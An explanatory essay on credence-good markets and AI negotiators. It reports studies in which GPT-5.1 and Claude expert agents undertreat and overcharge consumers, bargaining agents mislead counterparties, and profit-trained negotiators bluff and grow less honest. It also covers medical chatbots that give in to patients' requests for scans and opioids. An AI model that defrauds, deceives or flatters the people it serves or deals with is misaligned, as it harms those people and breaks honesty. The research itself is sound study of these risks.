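- *Overtreatment* is doing too much, such as replacing parts that were fine and charging for them.
- *Overcharging* is billing for work not done, such as a new filter that the mechanic never fitted.

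A customer can notice undertreatment because the car still has its fault. After overtreatment or overcharging, the car runs well, so the customer has no reason to complain. An insufficient repair is entirely wasted, and an excessive one wastes the extra parts and labour. Overcharging only moves money from customer to mechanic. But if fear of overcharging keeps people away from garages, trade shrinks as it does in Akerlof's car market.

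### A market for repairs in numbers

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) takes its model from that earlier work. Four experts compete for four consumers. Each consumer has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10 to the consumer. The big treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while the small treatment costs 2 and solves only a small one. Each expert posts a whole-number price for each treatment. Consumers compare the prices, then pick an expert or stay out of the market, which pays 1.6. Anyone who picks an expert must accept the treatment and pay the bill, even if the problem remains.

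Honest treatment costs 4 on average and creates 10 in value, so each visit can produce a gain of 6, or 24 for the whole market. How much of this gain the market achieves, and who gets it, depends on the rules.

**With no rules**, an expert who cares only about money always gives the small treatment and charges the price of the big one, P. The consumer has an even chance of a cure, so the visit is worth 5 − P on average, which beats 1.6 only if P is 3 or less. An expert earns 1 at a price of 3 and nothing at 2, so competition brings the price down to 3. Consumers gain 2 each, experts gain 1 per consumer, and the market produces 12, half of what it could. Consumers know that experts cheat but come anyway because the low price makes up for it. Those with big problems pay 3 for nothing, and would have refused if they had known the diagnosis.

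**Verifiable treatment.** Now the consumer can see which treatment they received, and the expert must charge the price posted for it. This rules out overcharging, but the consumer still can't tell whether the treatment was the right one. The expert will choose whichever treatment has the larger markup (price minus cost). If that is the small treatment, the consumer gains at most 2. If it is the big one, every problem gets solved, but the lowest profitable price is 7, so the consumer gains 3. With equal markups, the expert earns the same from either treatment, so they have no reason to misreport the diagnosis. Prices of 3 and 7 give a markup of 1 on each, and the consumer pays 5 on average and gains 5. An expert who posts such prices should therefore win all the customers.

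An expert who charges the same markup on two treatments gains nothing by lying about which one the buyer needs, so equal markups signal honesty. Buyers can check the markups by subtracting each treatment's cost from its price. This works only if buyers know those costs and experts treat honestly when cheating would earn them nothing extra.

Under liability, the expert must solve the problem, which rules out undertreatment. The expert also has no reason to overtreat, since they can give a small treatment and bill for a big one. Every consumer therefore pays P and gains 10 − P. The expert's average cost is 4, so competition brings P down to 5. Experts still overcharge, but consumers expect it and gain as much as they would under verifiable treatment.

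| Rule | Frauds still possible | Predicted price, small / big | Consumer's average gain | Expert's gain per consumer | Market total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all three | any / 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiable treatment | under- and overtreatment | 3 / 7 | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | overtreatment, overcharging | any / 5 | 5 | 1 | 24 |

AI companies also sell a credence good. They bill by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a dishonest provider could greatly inflate the count without detection. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes making charges verifiable through receipts that tie each one to a call the provider accepted. Like the old filter a mechanic hands back, a receipt is evidence that the work was done but not that the customer needed it.

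### Fifty markets that mostly failed

Erlei and Meub had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, play all eight roles, with the experts as seller agents and the consumers as buyer agents. The experts came in four versions: one had no stated goal (the default), one had to maximise its own payoff, one had fairness between itself and the consumer as its only goal, and one had to maximise the two sides' total payoff. The researchers ran 50 single-round markets for each combination of goal and rule.

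With no rules, the default and self-interested experts always planned to give the small treatment and charge for the big one. They set the price of the big treatment at 7 or 8 on average, so a visit would have cost a consumer 2 or 3 more than it was worth, and no consumer went to them. The fair experts planned mostly honest treatment, but they also charged 8 and had no customers. The welfare-maximising experts, whose prices averaged 2 for the small treatment and 6 for the big one, attracted nearly every consumer.

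In the markets with verifiable treatment, consumers seem to have compared experts' higher prices and ignored what the gap between each expert's two prices implied about its incentives. Self-interested experts posted average prices of 5 and 9, a markup of 3 on each treatment. In theory, equal markups should keep experts honest and give consumers an average gain of 3, yet no consumer came. Default experts posted 4 and 7, which made the small treatment more profitable and left consumers an expected gain of 1, less than they would have earned by staying out. Every consumer came to them. Consumers were still right to avoid the self-interested experts, because fraud was widespread among them even where it earned them nothing.

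With liability, every consumer returned to the market, whatever the experts' goal. But the default and self-interested experts charged 8 instead of the 5 that competition should have produced, so the consumer gained 2 from a visit and the expert gained 4.

### Sixteen rounds, and the value of a name

The researchers then let the same eight agents trade for 16 rounds, with 15 markets per condition. They left out liability, which had already solved the participation problem. Experts who found no customers cut their prices, and from the fourth round almost all consumers of self-interested experts entered the market. The experts didn't become more honest. In the markets without rules, they left every big problem unsolved and charged about 4, so a visit was worth about 1 on average, less than consumers would have got by staying at home.

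In half of these markets the experts had fixed names, so a consumer could avoid one who had cheated them before. With default experts, this appeared to help. The four consumers together earned $184 over 16 rounds when they could recognise experts and $103 when they could not. With self-interested experts, they earned $160 when they could not recognise experts but only $55 when they could, which is less than the $102 they would have had by staying out of the market throughout. Erlei and Meub conclude that the consumers failed to use what they knew to discipline the experts.

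The averages in the paper's tables suggest that much of the gap arose because consumers in the anonymous markets happened to have more small problems. Self-interested experts undertreated every big problem in both kinds of market, and consumers paid nearly the same price (4.11 with names, 3.95 without), so the $105 difference must come mostly from the share of consumers with small problems. The reported incomes imply that this share was about 69% in the anonymous markets and 48% in the others. Names can't have caused this difference, because consumers choose an expert before anyone diagnoses them.

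The same calculation weakens the evidence that default experts served consumers better when consumers could recognise them. Recognisable experts undertreated in 87% of cases, compared with nearly all cases otherwise. That difference probably explains less than half of the $81 gain, because these consumers also had more small problems. The calculation also casts doubt on the finding that verifiable treatment made the default markets less efficient. Efficiency is the share of the possible gain over staying out that a market achieves, and it fell from 47% to 9% in the anonymous markets. But the experts undertreated practically every big problem with or without verifiable treatment, and more consumers took part when treatment was verifiable. An uneven mix of problems would again account for most of the fall. The markets do show that neither names nor verifiable treatment made a self-interested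 GPT-5.1 expert honest.

### People playing the same game

Dulleck and colleagues ran the original experiment with 936 students, who also played for 16 rounds and were paid according to their results. The table compares the students' competitive, anonymous markets with those of GPT-5.1.

| Experts and rule | Consumers who entered | Big problems undertreated | Average price paid | Customers per active expert |
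|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, no rules | 73% | 73% | 5.35 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.1 default, no rules | 77% | nearly 100% | 4.66 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.1 self-interested, no rules | 67% | 100% | 3.95 | 3.2 |
| People, verifiable treatment | 88% | 53% | 5.19 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.1 default, verifiable treatment | 99% | 100% | 2.70 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.1 self-interested, verifiable treatment | 89% | 97% | 2.67 | 3.2 |
| People, liability | 99% | impossible | 5.42 | 2.3 |

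Human sellers also cheated a great deal, and human consumers in the market without rules earned less than they would have by staying out. Liability helped them, raising efficiency from 13% to 92% in the competitive markets, while verifiable treatment raised it only to 34%. In markets where each consumer faced a single seller, verifiable treatment did not raise efficiency (18% without it, 16% with it). Dulleck and colleagues call the effect of verifiable treatment minor at best. Erlei and Meub, who compare their agents only with the competitive markets, write that it strongly improves efficiency for people. Dulleck and colleagues' reading seems fairer to the whole experiment.

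Human sellers also rarely used equal markups. When treatment was verifiable and sellers faced no competition, equal-markup prices made up about 4% of offers. The most common pair of prices was 6 and 8, which looks like an even split of the gains but rewards undertreatment.

People varied more than the AI experts. In the single-seller markets without rules, 27% of human sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, while a similar share always undertreated. Among human consumers, 57% traded again in the round after a successful treatment, but only 32% did so after an undertreatment. A customer who leaves a dishonest mechanic may find an honest one, but switching helps much less if every garage in town runs the same model with the same instructions. The GPT-5.1 consumers also tended to choose the cheapest expert, so a single expert often served three of the four consumers.

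### Telling the expert what to care about

An expert's honesty depended far more on the goal it was given than on names or verifiable treatment. In the repeated markets without rules, experts told to care about fairness undertreated 2–5% of big problems, and those told to maximise total payoff undertreated 3–6%. Efficiency was at least 85% in both cases. However, the experts told to care about fairness gave the big treatment to about a quarter of consumers with small problems, which wasted 4 each time.

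The welfare-maximising experts lost about $60 per market, while their consumers earned $405. A price only moves money between expert and consumer, so raising it doesn't increase total welfare. Each consumer who stays away reduces the total by 4.4, the difference between 6 and 1.6. An expert instructed to maximise total welfare therefore has reason to attract consumers, even at prices that don't cover its own costs. Consumers picked the cheapest offers and paid 3.4 on average for treatments that cost a little over 4. No garage could use such an agent for long without a subsidy or a price floor.

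When treatment was verifiable, fair experts earned between 0.85 and 1.15 a round, more than self-interested experts did. But all the experts in a market had the same goal, so this doesn't show that a fair expert would survive among self-interested rivals.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) paired human consumers with human experts who could hand their decisions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and choose its goal. When consumers could not see the goals and there were no rules, 53% of them chose a self-interested AI expert, whose prices were lower, and 20% chose one that maximised total payoff. When the goals were visible, the shares were 11% and 58%, and the market achieved 74% of its potential income instead of 52%. Disclosure thus had much of the effect that liability has. But the experimenter guaranteed that the stated goals were true. A real firm could advertise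 an agent that looks after consumers and run a self-interested one, so consumers could not rely on the stated goal unless someone could inspect the agent's instructions. The firm would also have a motive to mislead them, since without rules experts earned most when they used a self-interested AI and consumers didn't know its goal.

Erlei's results also partly address the most obvious weakness of the GPT-5.1 study, which is that it tested only one model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet behaved much the same when it played both sides. No consumers entered the market without liability, and all of them did with it. The model also undertreated human consumers whenever the rules allowed, although its instructions said that real people would bear the result. Without rules, those people were less likely to approach it than a human expert (44–50% against 66%), but liability removed the difference. Even with liability,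 four consumers jointly gained 7.6 under the untrained version, compared with 10.1 under human experts, because the model charged more.

The evidence comes from only two old models, and their motives came from prompts. Even the default expert was told to act as a participant, find a strategy and plan ahead, in a game with neutral labels and no patients or cars. Its readiness to cheat may be a poor guide to how a medical chatbot trained to treat patients would behave. The game also simplifies the market. Its experts always diagnose correctly and everyone knows the costs, whereas real mechanics make honest mistakes and few drivers know what a gearbox costs the garage. Drivers would therefore find it harder to read the signal in equal markups, which buyers missed even in the experiment.

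### What happens in medicine

Medicine offers some field evidence, though it rarely separates fraud from error. An AI adviser can undertreat without a profit motive. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that in a 2026 test on cases written by clinicians, OpenAI's consumer health tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. Newer general models did better in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used different cases, involving breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of 8% of high-risk cases, and Grok 4.1 did so in 22%. Models can also overtreat by agreeing to what patients want. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), models playing emergency doctors gave in to simulated patients who wanted a CT scan 44% of the time, and to those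 who wanted opioids 27% of the time.

American hospitals and insurers disagree about overcharging. Many doctors now use AI scribes, software that drafts the notes of a visit, and those notes support the codes that determine the bill. HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) reports an estimate that hospitals' AI coding added $2.3 billion to spending over three years. The estimate comes from a data firm tied to the insurers' association, and an expert on the hospitals' side replied that the records had simply become more accurate. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* also acknowledges that doctors may have billed too little before. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) instead criticizes insurers that add unsupported diagnoses to collect more from Medicare, the public scheme for older Americans.

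A study at the University of California, San Francisco, examined the effect of AI scribes on billing across 1.2 million visits to 1,565 physicians, according to Digital Health Insights. Physicians with AI scribes billed for 1.81 more units of work a week, worth about $3,000 a year per physician. They also saw 0.8 more patients a week, so part of the increase was extra work. Insurers did not reject more of their claims, but this is weak evidence of honest billing, because an insurer judges a claim largely by the record that the scribe helped to write. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that the accuracy of these tools may be hard to verify. Comparing a sample of bills with recordings of the visits would test the billing more directly.

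The strongest field evidence concerns AI that advises the patient. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long randomised experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. Some patients were offered a chatbot before seeing the doctor. Only 17% of them used it, but across everyone offered it, the share who left with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share who had a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Total spending did not change. Prescriptions fell more among doctors who had prescribed most before the experiment, as one would expect if better-informed patients were resisting overtreatment.

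But the chatbot had its own bias, toward tests and away from medicine. It attached warnings to about nine in ten mentions of antibiotics or traditional Chinese medicine, and recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues trace this to developers' fear of legal liability. A developer risks blame if a drug harms someone, while patients and the health system pay for a needless test. Patients may therefore have received less unnecessary medicine but more unnecessary tests. The researchers found no sign of worse health in the short term, but they could not tell how many of the missing prescriptions patients had needed, and they leave open whether patients were better off overall. Doctors treated their other patients just as before, so the chatbot did not protect anyone without access to it.

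## Bargaining when one agent knows the other's limit

In the expert markets, sellers posted prices and consumers could only accept one or stay away. When a buyer and a seller negotiate the price, each side's most valuable secret is its reservation price, the worst price it would accept. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the example of a kilogram of rice. The buyer can get the same rice elsewhere for $2.00 and so will pay no more than that. The seller can sell it elsewhere for $1.00 and so will take no less. Any price in between leaves both better off than walking away, and the surplus to be divided is $1.00.

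The price determines how the seller and buyer split that dollar. At $1.50 each gains 50 cents, and at $1.80 the seller gains 80 cents and the buyer 20. Economists call the even split the Nash bargaining solution and use it as a benchmark for two bargainers who know each other's limits. The *seller's advantage* measures how far a deal departs from that split. It is the seller's gain minus the buyer's, as a share of the surplus, so it is 0 at $1.50, 0.6 at $1.80 and 1 at $2.00.

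### What theory predicts

As with the car of known quality, a seller who knows the buyer's limit and can make one final offer takes nearly all the surplus. Here, the seller does so by asking for $1.99.

If the buyer makes the final offer without knowing the seller's limit, which is equally likely to be anything from $1.00 to $2.00, the seller accepts an offer of p dollars with probability p − 1, and the buyer then gains 2 − p. The buyer's average gain is (p − 1)(2 − p), which is highest at p = 1.50. So the buyer offers $1.50, the seller refuses half the time, and the buyer gains 25 cents on average. A buyer who knew the seller's limit was $1.00 could offer $1.01 and gain 99 cents.

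When bargaining lasts several rounds, the informed side can also use delay. A seller who refuses to lower the price may convince the buyer that the seller's limit is high. Miceli-Barone and colleagues cite two papers from the 1980s, one by William Samuelson and one by Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry, as predicting that the informed side gets most of the surplus.

When neither side knows the other's limit, some worthwhile trades fail because each side can get a better price by misstating its own limit. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade if both sides are free to walk away and no outsider adds money.

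A game that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson analysed the same year shows how this happens. Buyer and seller simultaneously name a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Suppose each limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between $1 and $2. In the standard solution, a buyer willing to pay $1.60 bids about $1.48 and a seller willing to take $1.40 asks for about $1.52, so they miss a deal worth 20 cents. They trade only if the buyer's limit is at least 25 cents above the seller's, and on average they lose about 16% of the possible combined gain.

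### Agents that did worse for knowing more

Miceli-Barone and colleagues had AI agents play a version of this game with up to six rounds. In each round, both agents sent an offer and a written message. The goods were ten cheap groceries and household items, and the researchers drew new limits for every negotiation. For rice, the seller's limit lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a worthwhile deal always existed. An agent that did not get the other side's exact limit got the range it was drawn from. Each of five models negotiated against itself 80 times under each of four information conditions.

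The table gives the seller's average share of the surplus. At least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal, so the buyer received nearly all the rest.

| Model | Neither knows the other's limit | Only the seller knows | Only the buyer knows | Both know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 29% | 68% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 28% | 64% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51% | 33% | 62% | 46% |
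| GPT-5.5 | 56% | 41% | 67% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 60% | 42% | 64% | 43% |

With every model, the uninformed side won the larger share, contrary to the prediction. When only the seller knew the other side's limit, the seller's advantage ranged from −0.17 to −0.41. In the rice example, with limits of $1.00 and $2.00, an advantage of −0.41 means a price of about $1.29, even though the seller knew that the buyer would pay $2.00.

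The buyer is equally ignorant in the first two columns of figures, which differ only in whether the seller knows the buyer's limit. Knowing it reduced the seller's share of the surplus by 15 to 19 percentage points, and knowing the seller's limit reduced the buyer's share by 6 to 21 points. The theoretical papers assume somewhat different bargaining rules, so they don't predict exact results for this game. But an agent that learns the other's limit can usually bargain as if it had not, so a loss this large looks like poor play.

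The informed agents tried to mislead the uninformed ones but still came away with less. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated the informed agents' honesty between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest), where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one negotiation, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller that would have accepted $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, scoring 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale.

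These scores are a rough measure. GLM 5.2, a judge from another company, ranked the study's sixteen experiments by honesty in almost the same order as GPT-5.2 did. But when one of the researchers rated 20 negotiations by hand, GPT-5.2 gave the same score only 27% of the time and was usually more lenient. The main result is based on prices, which do not depend on any judge.

### Why the secret did not help

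One of two explanations that Miceli-Barone and colleagues offer is anchoring, in which a first offer pulls the rest of a negotiation towards it. Uninformed agents opened as though the other side's limit lay near the end of the range that was best for them, typically about a fifth of the way in. For rice, a buyer would open at $1.38, although sellers' limits average $1.65. Such openings went beyond the other side's true limit 66% of the time for uninformed buyers and 71% for uninformed sellers, compared with 5–7% when both sides knew the limits. The uninformed agents then conceded more than usual, but their openings were extreme enough that they still finished ahead. Not knowing the limit left them free to make impossible demands, which the researchers compare to the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that weakness can be a strength in bargaining.

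The other explanation is that informed agents gave in too easily. They made slightly less demanding opening offers than when both sides knew the limits, and they conceded more. Informed sellers' last offers were worse for themselves by 0.13 of the surplus, and informed buyers' by 0.21. Knowing that a deal was available seems to have made them settle, although they could have used that knowledge to hold out.

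To separate the effect of messages from that of offers, the researchers had GPT-5.2 negotiate using offers alone. Without messages, the price between an informed seller and an uninformed buyer rose from 0.18 of the surplus below the midpoint to 0.10 below it. The uninformed seller's advantage hardly changed. Most of the reversal therefore came from the offers. Since informed sellers did better without messages, the buyers' messages must have helped buyers more than the sellers' misleading messages helped sellers.

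*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in a more complicated negotiation, where models haggled over ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Some agents received a ranked list of what the other side cared about, but not its limit. A seller with this list could have agreed to the buyer's favourite colour in return for a higher price. But when sellers had the list, the buyer's score rose from 0.65 to 0.72, where 1 is the buyer's ideal contract, and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's drop is small enough that chance might explain it, but the list clearly didn't help the seller.

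The agents' written reasoning showed that they had understood what the other side wanted, but they tended to grant it without asking for anything in return. Making them name a concession and a demand before every offer did not make the deals more efficient. The final price followed the first price proposed much more closely than it followed how much either side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues cite some contrary evidence, a 2024 paper by Deng and colleagues in which language models exploited private information when bargaining over price alone. The result in *Used Car Salesbots?* may also depend on its design. Every agent faced a copy of itself, so the same model always played both the soft informed agent and the bold uninformed one. A firmer opponent might have ignored the bold openings. The researchers also did not vary the width of the ranges, and a narrower range would leave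 an uninformed agent less room to guess in its own favour. The reversal did not appear in Qwen3-8B, an older and smaller model, whose prices favoured the seller in every condition.

### Training an agent for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B, which they trained to bargain for money. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned higher rewards. The reward was the trained agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal, and did not take honesty into account. In separate runs, they trained a buyer against an untrained seller and a seller against an untrained buyer. During training, only the trained side knew the other's limit. They tried two training algorithms, GRPO and CISPO, and tested each trained agent under all four information conditions.

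The table shows how far training moved the average price towards the trained side, as a share of the surplus.

| Trained side and algorithm | Only the trained side knows the other's limit | Both know | Only the other side knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Buyer, CISPO | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Seller, GRPO | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
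| Seller, CISPO | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.49 |

Both sides improved greatly under the conditions they trained in. A shift of 0.47 is 47 cents on the bag of rice. The trained buyer gained far more when it knew the seller's limit, so it seems to have learned to use that information. The trained seller gained about as much without the buyer's limit as with it. It seems to have learned to demand a high price from anyone, which an untrained buyer could not resist. Keeping a shopper's budget secret would have protected them from a seller that relied on knowing it, but it did not protect them from this one.

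Honesty fell along with the other side's share. On the scale from 0 to 4, it dropped by about 0.35 for trained buyers and by 0.44 or 0.72 for trained sellers, depending on the algorithm. El and Zou's sales pitches also became slightly less truthful without any reward for lying, but the drop here is much larger. Honesty also fell for goods costing up to $10,000, although training used only goods under $10.

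The seller trained with CISPO exploited its information advantage the most. When it alone knew the other side's limit, its average price was slightly above what the good was worth to the buyer, which on the bag of rice would be about $2.03 for a buyer with a limit of $2.00. The sale price is the midpoint between the buyer's bid and a seller's price that is no higher, so the buyer can overpay only by mistakenly bidding above its own limit. A fixed spending cap on the buyer agent, enforced by ordinary software, would have prevented these purchases, but it would not have stopped the seller from taking all of the surplus.

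This seller also drove away customers, reducing the share of its negotiations that ended in a deal by 28 percentage points. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, prices moved in the seller's favour rather than settling near an even split, and fewer deals closed than between two untrained agents.

Messages mattered more after training than before. Without them, the CISPO buyer's price advantage almost disappeared. The CISPO seller still got a high price in the deals that closed, but when only the buyer knew the other side's limit, the share of negotiations that ended in a deal fell from 63% to 2.5%. So the seller's high price came from its offers, while its messages kept the buyer from walking away.

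### Other trained negotiators

Larger models respond to this kind of training too. In *Learning to Sell*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a seller with 30 billion parameters to handle three products and three buyers at once. The seller could send only seven messages in total, and each buyer would buy at most one product. The buyers were AI agents that an earlier project had trained to bargain hard. The seller never saw the buyers' limits, which ranged from 40% to 115% of the list price, and had to work them out from the buyers' replies.

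The seller's score was its profit as a share of what it would earn by selling every product at its list price. Training raised this share from 18.4% to 42.5%, while GPT-5.4, a much more capable general model, reached 31.5%. The trained seller sold 65% of the products, compared with GPT-5.4's 78%, but earned more because it turned down low offers that GPT-5.4 tended to accept.

In one negotiation, the selling agent sold a video recorder that had cost it $55.99 to a buyer who would have paid up to $147.60. The seller asked for $160 and accepted the buyer's offer of $140, which gave it 92% of the surplus without learning the buyer's limit or needing to lie. In the same exchange, it refused $40 for a different recorder, truthfully saying that the offer was below its cost. Liu and colleagues did not measure honesty, so this example can't show whether the agent usually told the truth.

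Some of the extra profit came from better matching of products to buyers, not at buyers' expense. The trained seller sold each product to the buyer who valued it most 69% of the time, up from 54% before training. Selling a recorder to someone who values it more creates surplus, so the seller may earn more even if no buyer is worse off. The study does not separate this gain from the effect of tougher pricing.

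Buyers can use the same method. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a 30-billion-parameter buyer captured 84% of the surplus in the deals it closed, compared with 24% before training and 44% for GPT-5.4. In one example, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70. The untrained model opened at $50 and soon offered its whole budget. After training, it opened at $10, rose to $30 and told the seller "I can go no higher", although it could have paid $26 more. The seller accepted $30. People bluff like this too, and many would not call it fraud. But here too, the training had rewarded only a low price and staying within budget.

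Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*. Neither side in their negotiations knew the other's limit, and in some cases no worthwhile deal existed. They first trained two small models to imitate transcripts of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, bargaining with itself. This roughly doubled the small models' share of the surplus. As a buyer facing GPT-4.1, the 8-billion-parameter model went from 22% to 41%. The models also closed fewer deals. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, the larger one closed 49% of the possible deals, down from 97%. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes. The buyer's share fell to 20%, and the seller closed 99% of deals.

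Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which gave nothing for walking away and something for almost any deal, so the models learned to close deals. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rewards in the other three studies also gave zero for no deal, and those agents became tougher. The reward also penalized a model for accepting a worse offer than one it had already refused. This may have contributed, because the safest way to avoid the penalty is to refuse very little. Reinforcement learning on deals therefore doesn't automatically produce a hard bargainer. The result depends on the details of the reward, and a firm that rewards profit will probably get a different agent from one that rewards completed sales.

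The same researchers also ran 15,000 negotiations between five general models without special training. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its own limit, then steadily lowered its price. It took 77% of the surplus and still closed 96% of the possible deals without knowing the buyers' limits. Like the results for trained sellers, this suggests that how an agent bargains can matter more than what it knows. The results also mean that some general models bargain hard when their instructions explain how, as Bergemann and colleagues' instructions did.

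### From simulated buyers to real ones

None of these trained agents negotiated with people. Most of the evidence on negotiations with people concerns untrained models, and it suggests that they also give in easily. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which people easily exploited AI negotiators through persistence and manipulative prompts, and a 2026 study in which models conceded where a person would have held out. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), people and language models played the same trading game. The models made cautious offers and accepted most of those they received. However, *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that several untrained models made up better offers from elsewhere, a common bluff among human negotiators, and that OpenAI's o4-mini did so most.

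The closest evidence on trained agents comes from eBay, where buyers and sellers can haggle by exchanging offers. Bergemann and colleagues describe a 2022 paper by Green and Plunkett, who trained buyer agents on records of past eBay negotiations. The agents outperformed human buyers by opening lower and bargaining for longer. A study of 25 million eBay negotiations likewise found that patient and experienced people got better prices. So the tactics that training produces in simulations work in a real market, at least when the bargaining consists mainly of numbers. It is harder to predict how well a profit-trained agent would do while chatting with a shopper. Unlike a model, which keeps answering politely, a shopper may get angry and leave, but shoppers also get tired, which could help the agent.

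For now, a firm that simply gives a general model its customers' limits and tells it to bargain may gain little, and in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' markets it would have lost money. This protection is fragile because it comes from tendencies that models acquire in general training, and nobody designed it to protect buyers. Newer models may lose it, although GPT-5.5 was not consistently better than GPT-5.2 at using the information it was given.

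The greater risk comes from firms that train their agents with profit as the reward. This isn't expensive, since each of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' training runs took eight graphics processors for at most a day, and a retailer already records the prices and costs needed to calculate the reward. Researchers are openly working towards such agents. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) lists finding the buyer with the highest budget among its training aims. Each negotiation in these experiments was a single encounter, so they leave out the restraint a shop faces when it wants customers to return.

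An outsider might find it hard to tell from the conversation that a firm had trained its agent this way. In one example from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the model that had trained against itself wrote almost the same bland, friendly messages as the untrained one but made different offers. Someone checking a seller agent would therefore learn more by comparing its prices with its costs over many sales than by reading its chats.

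## How sellers infer what a buyer will pay

In the bargaining experiments, the researchers told some sellers the buyer's limit, but a real seller has to estimate it. AI mediators may make that easier, because a shopper who wants good advice has to explain what they need and why. Untrained models did worse when they knew the other side's limit, but they had to haggle, whereas a shop with a good estimate can show each customer a different price without haggling.

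Personalised pricing means charging different people different prices for the same thing based on data about them. It can lower prices for some buyers and raise them for others, so its effect on buyers as a group is hard to predict.

### Three buyers and a pair of headphones

Suppose a pair of headphones costs a shop $10 to supply. Ada would pay up to $100, Ben $60 and Cleo, who has the least money, $40. If all three bought a pair, the surplus would be $170.

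If the shop has to charge everyone the same, its best price is $60. It sells two pairs and makes a profit of $100, compared with $90 at a price of either $100 or $40. Ada gains $40, Ben pays his limit and Cleo doesn't buy.

Now suppose Ben and Cleo are students and the shop can offer a student price. At $60 only Ben would buy, for a profit of $50. At $40 both would, for a profit of $60. The shop therefore charges students $40 and Ada $100. The table adds two versions of fully personalised pricing, one in which the shop knows each buyer's limit exactly and one in which it charges 10% below the limit to be safe.

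| Pricing | Ada's gain | Ben's gain | Cleo's gain | Buyers' total gain | Shop's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price of $60 | $40 | $0 | does not buy | $40 | $100 |
| $40 for students, $100 for others | $0 | $20 | $0 | $20 | $150 |
| Everyone pays their exact limit | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $170 |
| Everyone pays 10% below their limit | $10 | $6 | $4 | $20 | $150 |

Cleo gets headphones in every row except the top one, but she gains only in the last. The Sling, a publication on competition policy, argues that serving such buyers does them no good, since someone who would pay at most $2.65 for a dozen eggs and is charged $2.65 is no better off for buying them. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, replies that shops have imperfect data and often price below their best guess, which leaves the buyer a cushion. The Sling's argument holds where Cleo pays her maximum, and CCIA's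 holds in the last row. With the cushion, two of the three buyers do better than under a single price, but the buyers' total gain halves because Ada is $30 worse off.

The result also depends on who shares a group. If the shop could tell only Cleo apart, Ada and Ben would still pay $60 and Cleo would pay $40, so nobody would lose. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, cite a 2015 proof by Bergemann, Brooks and Morris that grouping buyers can raise their total gain. In a large market with equal numbers of Adas, Bens and Cleos, the best grouping for buyers would give each set of one Ada, one Ben and one Cleo a total gain of $70 instead of $40. But the shop chooses the groups, and it would earn no more from that grouping than from a single price.

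A buyer with a low limit also doesn't necessarily have a low income. Nordqvist (2026), in *Personalized grocery prices could help most shoppers while costing others more*, notes that people with similar incomes differ in how urgently they need a product and what else they could buy. Ada might be willing to pay $100 only because the old pair broke the night before a long flight.

### What a buyer agent gives away

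Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested whether a buyer agent reveals its user's spending limit even when nobody has told the agent that limit. The agent shopped for wireless headphones by talking to a seller agent that stocked five models, priced from $49.99 to $399.99. The researchers used six limits between $50 and $500.

Half of the buyer agents received a spending limit and strict orders to keep it confidential. The other half received a description of a person instead, such as a graduate student on a very tight budget, a consultant who flies often, or an audiophile who had spent thousands of dollars on home audio equipment. The researchers had privately assigned a limit to each description. They ran 60 conversations for each combination of limit and instruction type, for a total of 720.

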